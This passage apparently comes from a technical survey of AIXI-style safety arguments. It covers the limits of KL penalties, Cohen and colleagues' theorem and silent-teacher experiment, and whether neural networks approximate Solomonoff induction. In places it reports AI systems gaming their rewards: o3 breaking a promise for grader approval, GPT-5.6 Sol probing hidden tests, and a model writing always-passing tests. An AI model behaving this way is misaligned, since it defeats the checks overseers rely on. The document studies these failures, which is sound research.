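This explanation accounts for details that AIXI's definition does not. AIXI maximises expected reward from its first action, so its definition gives no reason for reward-seeking to grow during training or to differ between o3 and Olmo. The experiments also concern only part of the AIXI argument. They measure whether a model does what it thinks the grader wants. The late o3 broke a promise in order to earn approval, but it didn't try to take control of the grader.

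A closer example comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which reported in June 2026 on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model used some of its intermediate submissions to uncover information about a task's hidden tests. Cohen's argument and the explanation from varied training both lead one to expect this kind of curiosity about the source of reward. An agent that only wanted to complete its assignment could also benefit from knowing what counts as success.

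The 2026 evidence therefore agrees with the prediction from AIXI but gives little support to the theory behind it, because the explanation from varied training predicts the same results at least as well. A more informative experiment would give a trained system an easy, harmless way to find out whether its reward follows the task or the signal, and vary how far ahead the system has reason to plan. Cohen's argument implies that systems with longer horizons should test this more often even if their training is equally varied, whereas the explanation from varied training gives no particular reason to expect this.

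## Penalties that keep a trained system close to an imitator

Developers first train a language model to imitate people by having it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. The result, called a base model, writes roughly what a person might have written. Developers then tune it with rewards, for instance from a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. These rewards are never exactly right, and a very capable system might interfere with them. A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the tuned model's probabilities depart from the base model's. If people would almost never do something, the base model should give it a very low probability, and the penalty should stop the tuned model from doing it often.

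In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that penalising a tuned system for departing from its base model becomes an unreliable safeguard when the base model is a Bayesian imitator and the tuned system is very capable. Their proof uses Solomonoff induction as the imitator.

### How the penalty works

The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If β(y) is the base model's probability for an output y, and π(y) is the tuned model's, then

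KL(π‖β) = Σ_y π(y) × log₂(π(y) / β(y))

Developers either subtract a chosen multiple of this number from the average reward or limit how large the number can be. Suppose the base model gives an empty reply once in 1,024 times, and tuning changes only how often this happens.

| How often the tuned model gives an empty reply | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,024 | 0 bits |
| 10% | 0.5 bits |
| 50% | 4 bits |
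| Always | 10 bits |

If the base model never gave an empty reply, a tuned model that sometimes did would have an infinite KL divergence from it. Other measures, such as total variation distance, are more lenient. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved, so making a disaster 1 per cent likely adds the same amount to the distance whether the base model gave it a low probability or zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that when this distance is limited, only actions that are optimal for the reward become more likely, even if the base model copies a trusted person perfectly.

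Real base models are imperfect copies, which is also a problem for the KL penalty because a tuned system can stay close to the base model without staying close to the person it copies. Suppose a trusted operator never presses a certain button, but an imitator with limited data presses it 1 per cent of the time. The operator's KL divergence from the imitator is less than 0.02 bits, which is excellent imitation by the usual standard. A tuned system that also presses the button 1 per cent of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the operator.

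### The theorem about new situations

In the theorem, an imitator uses Solomonoff induction to predict trusted people's actions from a long record of their actions and observations. A function U, such as total reward, scores possible histories. The proof shows that when an event E happens for the first time, the imitator must assign some probability to the people suddenly maximising U.

1. Take any program ν that the imitator uses to predict the people's actions.
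2. Write a new program ν′ that copies ν until E happens. From then on, it searches for a policy that earns close to the highest possible score and follows it.
3. ν′ is longer than ν by at most Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d bits. The number u tells the search when to stop, and d covers the code for the search and the switch.
4. The starting weight of ν′ is therefore at least about 2^(−Δ) times that of ν. Both make the same predictions until E happens, so no earlier data can change this ratio.
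5. The same holds for every ν. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's weight therefore belongs to programs that predict the high-scoring policy.
6. As with dominance, the imitator gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that this policy gives it. A system that adopts the policy therefore has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits over all its remaining actions together.

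Each ν′ is a relative of the grue hypothesis, since it predicts that people will behave normally until E and quite differently afterwards.

The search can only estimate a policy's score from below, so it needs the number u to determine when it has come close enough to the maximum. Strictly, u is the target score multiplied by the probability of the history so far. One can usually choose a target that makes u a fairly round number, though the resulting score is slightly lower.

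The bound doesn't grow with the number of actions. If Δ is 200 bits, the system can follow the policy for a billion tokens with a total penalty of at most 200 bits. Even an allowance of 0.01 bits per token adds up to 10,000 bits over a million tokens. A system could imitate people until some simple new event happened and then use the accumulated allowance.

More training data helps very little. It can rule out a program that switches at an event in the record, but not one that switches at an event that has not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that reaching a certain time counts as an event, and some enormous numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions.

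The proof uses algorithmic information theory, the study of program length on which Solomonoff induction rests, in three places. The theory ensures that the imitator's hypotheses include ν′ for every ν, and that adding the switch reduces a program's weight by a limited factor. It also makes the pursuit of maximal reward simple, because a short program can search through all policies if running time is not penalised. This last step is the hardest to transfer, because such a slow search would lose most of its weight under a speed prior, and the proof would not work as it stands.

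The size of Δ matters too, because the theorem doesn't show that a lifetime limit below Δ would fail. Cohen and colleagues call d small, but code for a search tree and Bayes' rule could easily take hundreds of bits. The theorem also treats the system's whole existence as one long record. A chatbot that starts afresh with every conversation would incur Δ each time, whereas an agent that works on one project for weeks is closer to what the theorem assumes. Finally, the theorem doesn't show that a near-maximal reward is harmful. That depends on the separate argument that a capable agent could best secure its reward by taking control of it.

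### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The tuned agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and plain Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 from a small network that rates how positive a text sounds. The conversation ended after 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the base model for the penalty.

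A fixed KL penalty per token worked badly. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so high that the agent never learned anything. The researchers therefore designed the agent's network to keep the total KL divergence for each conversation within a limit of either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits), where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. They trained three agents with the higher limit and four with the lower, and discarded one of the four because it had earned much less reward than the others.

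With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rating network scored this as neutral, or 0.5. Silence raises the total score because empty lines are short, so more exchanges fit into 256 tokens. As an invented example, six ordinary exchanges scoring 0.9 each would total 5.4, while thirty silent ones scoring 0.5 each would total 15. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges.

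Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies. After those, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence. Agents with a limit of 10 nats used nearly all of it on the same strategy, with moderate success. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared transcripts and chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85 per cent of the time.

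Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations but kept the same limits on total divergence. This halved the allowance per token, yet the share of empty replies stayed about the same with the 10-nat limit and rose with the 20-nat limit. They advise developers to monitor total divergence rather than divergence per token.

Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agents had moved further from the people who wrote the training text than from Mixtral's imitation of them. This is a guess, because they didn't measure how often such conversations occur in the data.

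The experiment matches the theorem in one important respect: the agent incurred a penalty once, when it switched to a simple behaviour, and could then continue that behaviour with little further penalty. But no unprecedented event triggered the switch, and silence happens to be both simple and well rewarded, rather than being simple because it maximises reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that both the model and the training were too weak to show the failure in the theorem.

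### KL penalties in 2025 and 2026

It is no longer safe to say, as the 2024 paper does, that all cutting-edge language models are trained with a KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a leading Chinese model, notes that a weak penalty or none can give better results in areas such as mathematics. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty because it stabilises training, but periodically replaces the base model in the formula with a recent copy of the tuned one. Each replacement resets the divergence to zero, so the penalty no longer limits the distance from the original imitator.

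Where developers do use the penalty, it has had mixed success against over-optimisation, in which the reward score rises while quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2023, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to score well with an automated judge and used a stronger judge to assess the results. They tried no penalty and four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1. The stronger judge's assessments showed similar over-optimisation in every case.

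An experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) had a different outcome. A small model solved programming problems for a grader that it could fool by writing a test that always passed. The table shows the results under the instructions used in training.

| Training | Problems solved | Responses that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| Reward without a penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| Reward with a KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% |
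| Reward with a KL penalty applied only under the default instructions | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty prevented cheating but also removed most of the improvement. The version in the last row kept most of the improvement. It penalised changes in the model's behaviour under its default instructions and left the model freer to change under the special instructions used for training. Training can only reinforce cheating that the model has already tried, and this model never cheated in tests before training. The penalty may therefore have worked by keeping the model from discovering how to cheat, which would not stop a system clever enough to work that out unaided.

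How much a KL penalty helps also depends on the quality of the reward. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary learned reward, but a system tuned on a reward model trained to be pessimistic did better without it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that steering training towards regions where small changes to the network have little effect on the reward worked better than a KL penalty, because learned rewards are more accurate there.

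### Simpler arguments for the same conclusion

One can explain the silent teacher without Solomonoff induction. If a base model shows some behaviour with probability p, a tuned model can show it every time with a KL divergence from the base model of only ln(1/p) nats. A limit of 20 nats therefore permits any behaviour that the base model would show in at least one in about 485 million conversations. This follows from the definition of KL divergence and holds for any imitator, whatever its prior.

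*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives another simple argument, which applies when rewards are occasionally wrong by a huge amount. Suppose the base model has a probability of 1/t² of producing an output whose undeserved reward is at least t. For t = 1,000, raising that probability from one in a million to 1 per cent adds at least about 10 to the average reward and makes the penalty about 0.12 bits. For t = 1,000,000, raising it from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 adds as much reward, but the penalty is only about 0.0002 bits. So the penalty can approach zero while the reward stays high and the real quality doesn't improve.

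This argument requires errors with no upper limit, whereas Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers scores between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the penalty can give good results if extreme errors are rare enough and unrelated to true quality. They examined two open reward models, which seemed to have few extreme values, but they doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality.

The details of training also affect how common accepted wrong answers become. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) start from the known result that the best policy under a KL penalty preserves the base model's ratio between equally rewarded outputs. If the base model gives a correct answer 20 per cent of the time and a wrong answer that the grader accepts 5 per cent of the time, the ratio stays at 4 to 1. Li and colleagues then trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems without a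 penalty. Wrong answers initially made up about 13 per cent of accepted answers. When the grader accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, their share fell to 2.5 per cent. When it accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the final share averaged 16 per cent but varied widely between runs, and faster training raised the share by 60 percentage points.

A single wrong answer that works everywhere is a simple behaviour, so the result fits the prediction that tuning favours simple tricks. But Li and colleagues say it happens because tuning on any of the problems adjusts the same parameters, and their explanation doesn't involve the weight of short programs.

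The theorem adds a reason to expect that p will not become negligible. An ideal imitator must leave some probability for simple, inhuman behaviour in a new situation, however much data it has seen. None of these experiments tests that claim. A test would require choosing a simple behaviour that people never show and measuring its probability in unfamiliar situations for base models trained on more and more data. So far, only a weaker conclusion has transferred to trained models, namely that a KL penalty permits behaviour that is merely unlikely under the imitator. The definition of the penalty already implies this.

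### An imitator that asks for help

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no penalty based only on the model and its grader can guarantee fewer accepted wrong answers without losing correct ones. The training record would be the same if different accepted answers were the correct ones, so any guarantee needs further information about what people want.

Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative that gets this information by asking the person being imitated. Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda had described the method in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The imitator keeps a set of leading hypotheses about the person, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do. Here is an invented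 example with two hypotheses.

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort parcels by size | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Sort parcels by weight | 10% | 39% | 10% |
| Unplug the camera | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 30% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that gave both hypotheses equal weight would have a 0.5 per cent chance of unplugging the camera. A tuned system could then unplug it every time for a penalty of under 8 bits. If the cautious imitator is used instead, the penalty for any chance of unplugging the camera is infinite.

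The guarantee depends on a threshold α, which determines how much weight a hypothesis needs to belong to the set. If α is less than δ times the starting weight of the true hypothesis, the true hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the person.

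This protection requires the imitator to be very cautious. If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to describe, α must be below 2^(−1,000), and a vast number of unlikely hypotheses can then block an action. They may include the programs from the theorem that switch to maximising reward. When a simple new event occurs, those programs and the ordinary ones predict different actions from the person, so the imitator asks for help exactly when an ordinary imitator would be open to exploitation.

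Requests for help become rarer over time, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. But an imitator that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would meet this condition and still ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps, and it would never stop asking. If nobody is available to answer, the system may be unable to act.

Nobody knows how to compute the cautious imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues have no experiment to support this proposal. They suggest that a collection of separately trained models might replace the set of hypotheses, but hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the collection might lack an important hypothesis. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth says engineers could plausibly achieve caution about ambiguous situations, perhaps by detecting inputs unlike the training data.

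Staying close to a person also limits what a system can achieve. On a forum page about the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another answered that if one can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, one can probably extrapolate from past behaviour too. The reply was that rewards extend further, because a person can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps towards it. Cohen and colleagues accept the limitation and expect their approach to allow performance only somewhat better than human.

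## Neural networks as approximations to Solomonoff induction

The theorem about KL penalties treats a base model as Solomonoff induction. Real base models are neural networks, which turn an input into a prediction through a long series of calculations with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training usually uses gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. Unlike Solomonoff induction, this procedure does not list programs or weight them by length.

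People who compare neural networks with Solomonoff induction make three claims, which need different evidence. The first is that a network trained on suitable data can predict much as Solomonoff induction would. The second is that ordinary networks already have a similar bias towards simple explanations. The third, and most ambitious, is that this bias explains why networks generalise, meaning that they predict well on inputs outside their training data.

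### How log loss can produce a Bayesian predictor

A network can learn to predict like a Bayesian without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Suppose half of the training sequences contain only zeros and the other half are fair coin flips. Then 9/16 of all sequences begin with three zeros, and eight ninths of those come from the source that produces only zeros. The fourth symbol is therefore a zero in 17 out of 18 of these sequences, or about 94 per cent. To minimise its log loss, the network must assign this probability to a zero, as would a Bayesian who starts with equal weights on the two sources. The network's parameters don't change while it reads a new sequence, so the updating has to happen in its computation on that sequence.

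Researchers call this meta-learning, because training on many sources teaches the network to learn quickly about a new one. If the sources are drawn from all programs by coin flips, the same argument leads to Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024).

Nobody can calculate the universal prior M, but it is easy to sample from something close to it by feeding random instructions to a universal machine and recording what it prints. The researchers used a machine whose language has seven instructions, such as "add one to the current cell" and "print the current cell". Some programs run forever, so they stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols. They also limited each program to 200 memory cells. They prove that the distribution of the samples approaches M as these limits increase.

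Only about 0.02 per cent of random programs printed anything irregular. The researchers therefore built a second sampler that favours combinations of instructions common in those programs, which raised their share to 2.5 per cent. They prove that this kind of sampling still gives a universal prior, though for a different universal machine, provided that every finite program has a nonzero probability and that this probability shrinks to zero as programs get longer. The second sampler was not ready in time for the paper's experiments, so the networks trained on data from the first.

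### What the networks learned

The study compared five types of network in three sizes. Four were recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. These included LSTMs, which retain information longer, and two types with an extra stack or tape for storage. The fifth was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which can draw on all the earlier symbols directly. Each network trained on 64 million sequences.

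One experiment used data from small random decision trees, like those in the Pac-Man program based on AIXI, so the researchers could compute the exact Bayesian average. The largest transformers and LSTMs matched it almost perfectly. This is the best evidence in the paper because the correct predictions are known.

For data from random programs, the researchers could only calculate an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff induction. A program of k instructions contributes 7^(−k) to the prior, so Solomonoff induction loses at most about 2.8 bits per instruction. For a 20-instruction program, that is 56 bits, whereas guessing uniformly among the machine's 17 symbols would lose 1,046 bits over 256 symbols. Every type of network had a lower average loss than the upper limit. But the limit is loose because many other programs may print the same sequence, so a network can beat it and still lose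 much more than Solomonoff induction. Larger networks generally lost less, and all of them lost more on sequences from longer programs, as expected from the theory.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested these networks on 15 tasks they had not been trained on, such as reversing a string and adding binary numbers. The transformers' accuracy improved slightly, so training on random programs had taught them a little that was useful for other tasks.

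The networks failed most clearly on sequences longer than those they had trained on. They trained on 256 symbols and were tested on up to 1,024. The transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after the 256th symbol and were often ten times worse than those of the other networks. LSTMs performed best. The exact average over decision trees does not deteriorate in this way, so a network that matches a Bayesian predictor on data like its training data may still be computing something different.

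According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, an ideal learner would approach such data with a prior over the distributions that different universal machines produce, then infer which distribution the samples came from. This method is as uncomputable as Solomonoff induction.

### A small average error can hide large ones

In theory, a perfectly trained network equals the Bayesian mixture, but real training is never perfect. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) quantifies the resulting error. If a network's total log loss, averaged over its training sources, is η bits above the lowest possible, its total squared error, averaged over the same sources, is at most 0.69η higher than the mixture's. For a single source with starting weight w, however, the extra error can be of the order of η/w.

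The proof uses a predictor that copies the mixture except in one rare situation. Suppose a source's opening symbols occur in one training sequence in a million. After that opening, the predictor guesses each bit at random for N steps. This adds at most one bit of loss per step in those sequences, so the average loss rises by at most N millionths of a bit.

| How often the opening occurs | Bits guessed at random if the average loss may rise by 0.01 bits |
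|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 10 million |

The theorem implies that a network can be close to Solomonoff induction on average without being close to it everywhere. Someone who monitored only the average loss would hardly notice the discrepancies. The theorem shows that such predictors exist, but not that training produces them.

The choice of universal machine also matters more for approximate predictors. If two machines need at most c extra bits to imitate each other, exact predictors based on them differ by at most c bits in total loss. For an approximate predictor trained on one machine's programs and tested on the other's, Li and Teng's upper bound on the average error contains the term 4^c × η, where η is the training error. With c = 10, that term is about a million times the training error. With c in the hundreds, as Kolmogorov expected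 for reasonable machines, the bound is too large to be useful.

If someone can identify an important family of rare tasks in advance, developers can tighten the bound on the extra error for that family by giving it a share λ of the training data. The bound then has one term that grows with log(1/λ) and another that grows with η/λ, where η is the training error, and it no longer depends on how rare the tasks are in ordinary data. With a share of 1 per cent, the training error is multiplied by 100 instead of by a million or a billion.

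### Transformers as mixtures of simpler machines

Language models train mostly on text that people wrote, not on random programs. In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) nevertheless propose that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing prediction method. They report no new experiments, but collect findings for and against the proposal.

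Proponents of this comparison cite proofs that transformers can in principle carry out any computation. They also cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network with random parameters already contains small subnetworks that would do well on a task if trained alone. Training might then increase the influence of the useful subnetworks, much as Bayes' rule increases the weight of successful programs. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that networks give shorter programs more prior weight, which is the distinctive feature of Solomonoff induction. A network could contain every program and still weight them by something unrelated to length.

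Young and Witbrock cite evidence against the proposal from experiments in which transformers generalised better on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory than on tasks that need a stack or a tape. They suspect that the failure on longer sequences came from the transformers' method of encoding each symbol's position, since no position beyond 256 had occurred in training. If so, a different encoding might fix that problem.

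A fallback position is that a transformer resembles a Bayesian mixture of simpler machines with limited memory. This is more plausible but much less ambitious. Such a mixture has log-loss guarantees relative to the machines it includes, but it is not guaranteed to eventually learn every computable pattern.

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) review the research, much of it their own, in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. In their view, code, mathematics and literature come from a huge variety of processes, so training a model to predict them all amounts to training it on a biased but roughly universal distribution. They therefore consider large language models among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far, but acknowledge that the gap between the two is still large and will never close completely. One study they cite found that leading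 language models systematically violate a condition that exact Bayesian predictors must satisfy.

### Language models that compress pictures and speech

Any predictor can be used to compress files. Arithmetic coding stores each symbol in about as many bits as the predictor's log loss on it, so a symbol with a predicted probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. The size of the compressed file is therefore almost exactly the total log loss. The recipient runs the same predictor to recover the file.

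Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024) to test how widely a language model's abilities extend. The table gives some of their results, as Genewein and colleagues report them, with the compressed size as a percentage of the original. PNG is a standard image format, and FLAC is a standard audio format. Both transformers were trained on text.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
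|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| PNG | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, compressed images and speech better than formats designed for them. Presumably it picked up patterns in each file as it read, as a general predictor should. The comparison may overstate its advantage, because every compressor received the data in pieces of only 2,048 bytes, and programs like gzip rely on repetitions, which are fewer in short pieces.

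The small transformer compressed text well but more than doubled the size of the other files. We would expect it to do better if the transformer design by itself were strongly biased towards simple explanations of any data. Scale and varied training therefore seem to matter a great deal.

These figures leave out the size of the model, which the recipient also needs. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, far more than the one gigabyte of data being compressed. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for a better balance between model size and compression by training smaller transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound. According to Genewein's review, networks with up to 20 million parameters could beat the standard formats even after counting their own size, but only on kinds of data they had been trained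 on. Nobody knows what model size or training is needed to compress unfamiliar kinds of data well.

Neural networks have become the best lossless compressors for text and images, according to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026). The leading program in the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia, uses several neural networks to predict one bit at a time.

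*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good compression doesn't show that a model weighs programs by their length, as Solomonoff induction does. A million digits of π have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program prints them, but gzip compresses them hardly any further than it would random digits. A compressor can be excellent on ordinary files and still miss such regularities entirely.

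### Random networks prefer simple functions

The compression results come from trained models, so they can't separate what a network learned from the bias it had before training. Chris Mingard and colleagues studied that initial bias directly in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). According to Sterkenburg, they gave untrained networks random parameters and looked at which functions resulted.

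The functions were Boolean, meaning every input and output was 0 or 1. A function of seven inputs, for example, is a table of 128 outputs, one for each combination of inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ such tables, so if all were equally likely, a random draw would essentially never produce the table whose outputs are all 0.

Random networks produce some tables more often than others. Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of each function with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which gzip also uses. Roughly speaking, a table is simple by this measure if its later parts repeat earlier ones. The probability of getting a function f tracked 2^(−C(f)), where C(f) is its measured complexity, so each extra bit of complexity roughly halved the probability, as in the universal prior. The result changed little with how the researchers drew the random parameters.

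They suggest that this preference helps explain why networks generalise, because the patterns in real data tend to be simple too. They also note that networks qualitatively resemble Solomonoff induction, since both include all hypotheses in principle and exponentially favour simpler ones.

### Does matching a compressor show closeness to a universal prior?

Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but objects to the comparison. Every computable predictor has some measure of simplicity, because one can turn its probabilities into code lengths and call whatever gets a short code simple. If a network's measure agrees with a popular compressor's, that tells us which kind of simplicity the network favours, but not that this preference approximates Solomonoff's.

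Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity, so the finding isn't specific to Lempel-Ziv. But any measure they could calculate is computable, and several such measures could miss the same patterns. A test relevant to the universal prior would use functions that have a short program but no visible repetition, such as a large table filled by a good random number generator from a fixed starting value. If random networks produced those tables as rarely as truly patternless ones, their bias would depend on how well a function compresses under these measures rather than on the length of its shortest program.

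The best reply to Sterkenburg is to drop the word "universal" but keep the mathematics. Suppose one random network in a million computes the right table. By the log-loss bound for mixtures, a Bayesian who starts from random networks and updates on the answers will lose at most 20 bits in total over the 128 answers, whereas guessing loses 128 bits. The measured preference can therefore explain why simple functions are quick to learn, even if it doesn't resemble M. Sterkenburg could accept this, since he recommends working out which situations a learner's biases suit. It remains open whether gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian who starts from random networks.

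### Deep learning as cheap Solomonoff induction

In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel and Dmitry debate Bushnaq's sketch of why fitting a large network to data by gradient descent might amount to a crude version of Solomonoff induction. Bushnaq had presented the sketch in a talk at Apollo Research, which he stresses was oversimplified and not rigorous.

The sketch starts from another way of writing the universal prior, which gives equal weight to all programs of a fixed length, say, 100 bits. If a function needs only 10 bits, the other 90 can be anything, so 2⁹⁰ programs compute it, or one in 1,024. If a function needs 30 bits, about one in a billion programs compute it. Equal weights on programs therefore favour simple functions, because more programs compute them.

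Bushnaq proposes that a network's parameter settings play the role of programs. A simple function needs exact values for only a few parameters and leaves the others free, so it should take up more of the space of possible settings. A toy example (not from the discussion) is a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, with both parameters between −1 and 1. The product ab is within 0.01 of zero in about 5.6 per cent of settings, but within 0.01 of one half in only 0.7 per cent. "Always output zero" is more common because one parameter can take any value as long as the other is close to zero.

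Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, studies how quickly such regions shrink as the required fit becomes closer. If the share of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε^λ, the exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. It is usually d/2 when the best fit determines all d parameters, and smaller when some parameters can vary without changing the function. Dividing ε by 100 divides the share by 100 if λ is 1, but by 10²⁰ if λ is 10. Functions with a small coefficient therefore take up far more of the parameter space once there is enough data to require a close fit.

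Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge showed, according to Bushnaq, that for Turing machines with noise, the learning coefficient is in a sense a lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity. A function with a short program must then have a small coefficient. The reverse doesn't follow, and the result is for noisy Turing machines, not neural networks.

| Step in the explanation | Status |
|---|---|
| Among equally weighted programs of one length, simple functions have more programs | Proved |
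| For noisy Turing machines, a short program implies a small learning coefficient | Proved, in a certain sense |
| In neural networks, simple functions take up exponentially more of the space of settings | Observed for Boolean functions, with no general proof |
| Gradient descent finds functions in proportion to the space they take up | False in general |

The last step fails because gradient descent can reach a setting only through a series of small improvements. Dmitry and Kaarel illustrate this with parity functions, which output 1 when an odd number of the inputs in some hidden group are 1. With 50 inputs, 50 bits specify the group, and about 60 examples are usually enough to find it by solving linear equations. But any wrong group gives the right answer on exactly half of all possible input strings. A guess that is wrong about one input scores no better than a guess that is wrong about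 thirty, so small changes give gradient descent almost no information about which way to move. Dmitry adds that a network might still solve the problem indirectly, for instance if it had already learned some logic. Bushnaq agrees that what gradient descent can find matters a great deal, and describes his account as a first approximation.

Kaarel has doubts about the earlier steps too. He would like a proof that giving equal weight to circuits of logic gates favours simple functions, as giving equal weight to programs does, and a detailed account of how a network's parameters correspond to such circuits. He also suspects, from rough calculations, that infinitely wide networks with random parameters generalise poorly under Bayesian updating on Boolean functions. If he is right, an explanation of generalisation that applied equally well to those networks would wrongly predict that they generalise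 well.

He does see a resemblance to Solomonoff induction in networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. These networks seem to add up the outputs of many small circuits, each only slightly better than chance, similar to how Solomonoff induction averages over all the programs that fit the data. The evidence comes from a few toy problems, and nobody has shown that language models work the same way.

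### What a simplicity bias would tell us about new situations

Knowing which explanations networks tend to learn would matter for safety when two rules fit the training data equally well but lead to different behaviour later. If every supervisor in the training data wore a yellow vest, a system might learn to obey supervisors, or to obey anyone in a yellow vest. More data of the same kind can't separate the two rules, so which one the system learns depends on its built-in bias. If each extra bit of complexity halves a rule's probability, a rule that is 10 bits simpler is favoured by about 1,000 to 1.

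Some worrying behaviour would then look unlikely. A system that obeys until a certain day and rebels afterwards needs a more complicated rule, because just picking out one day in a century takes about 15 bits. This supports Wyeth's doubts about goals that suddenly change with the date. But a preference for simplicity does not protect against the yellow vest, which may well be simpler to recognise than a supervisor's authority.

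The measure of simplicity that the network follows also matters. The theorem about KL penalties relies on a short program that searches through every policy for one with a high reward, and the argument that the universal prior is malign relies on short programs that simulate universes. These programs are impractically slow, and their output would not count as simple under Lempel-Ziv compression. Evidence that random networks favour repetitive tables is therefore not evidence that trained networks favour these programs. That evidence also doesn't show that networks won't seek reward, since the late version of o3 came to do what it thought its grader wanted without searching every policy.

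Training changes what counts as simple for a neural network. Describing a jealous butler from scratch would take many bits, but a model trained on thousands of novels needs only a few words to predict how such a character will behave. The relevant simplicity bias for a language model is the one it has after training on text, which experiments on untrained networks can't measure.

Even a well-understood preference for simple explanations may not determine how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Genewein and colleagues stress that the Bayesian theory gives no guarantees outside the training distribution. The transformers that failed after the 256th symbol probably did so because of a detail of how they encoded positions, not because the correct continuation was complicated. A developer who knew only about the preference for simplicity would not have predicted the failure.

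Acting on predictions causes a further problem. Suppose a network trains on recordings of experts who know which of two boxes contains a prize. An expert reaching for the left box is good evidence that the prize is there. If the network later controls a robot and picks the left box at random, it may treat its own choice as the same kind of evidence and become confident that the prize is there. Genewein's review calls such mistakes causal delusions. They arise because prediction from recordings doesn't distinguish between seeing an action and choosing one, and a preference for simple explanations doesn't correct them.

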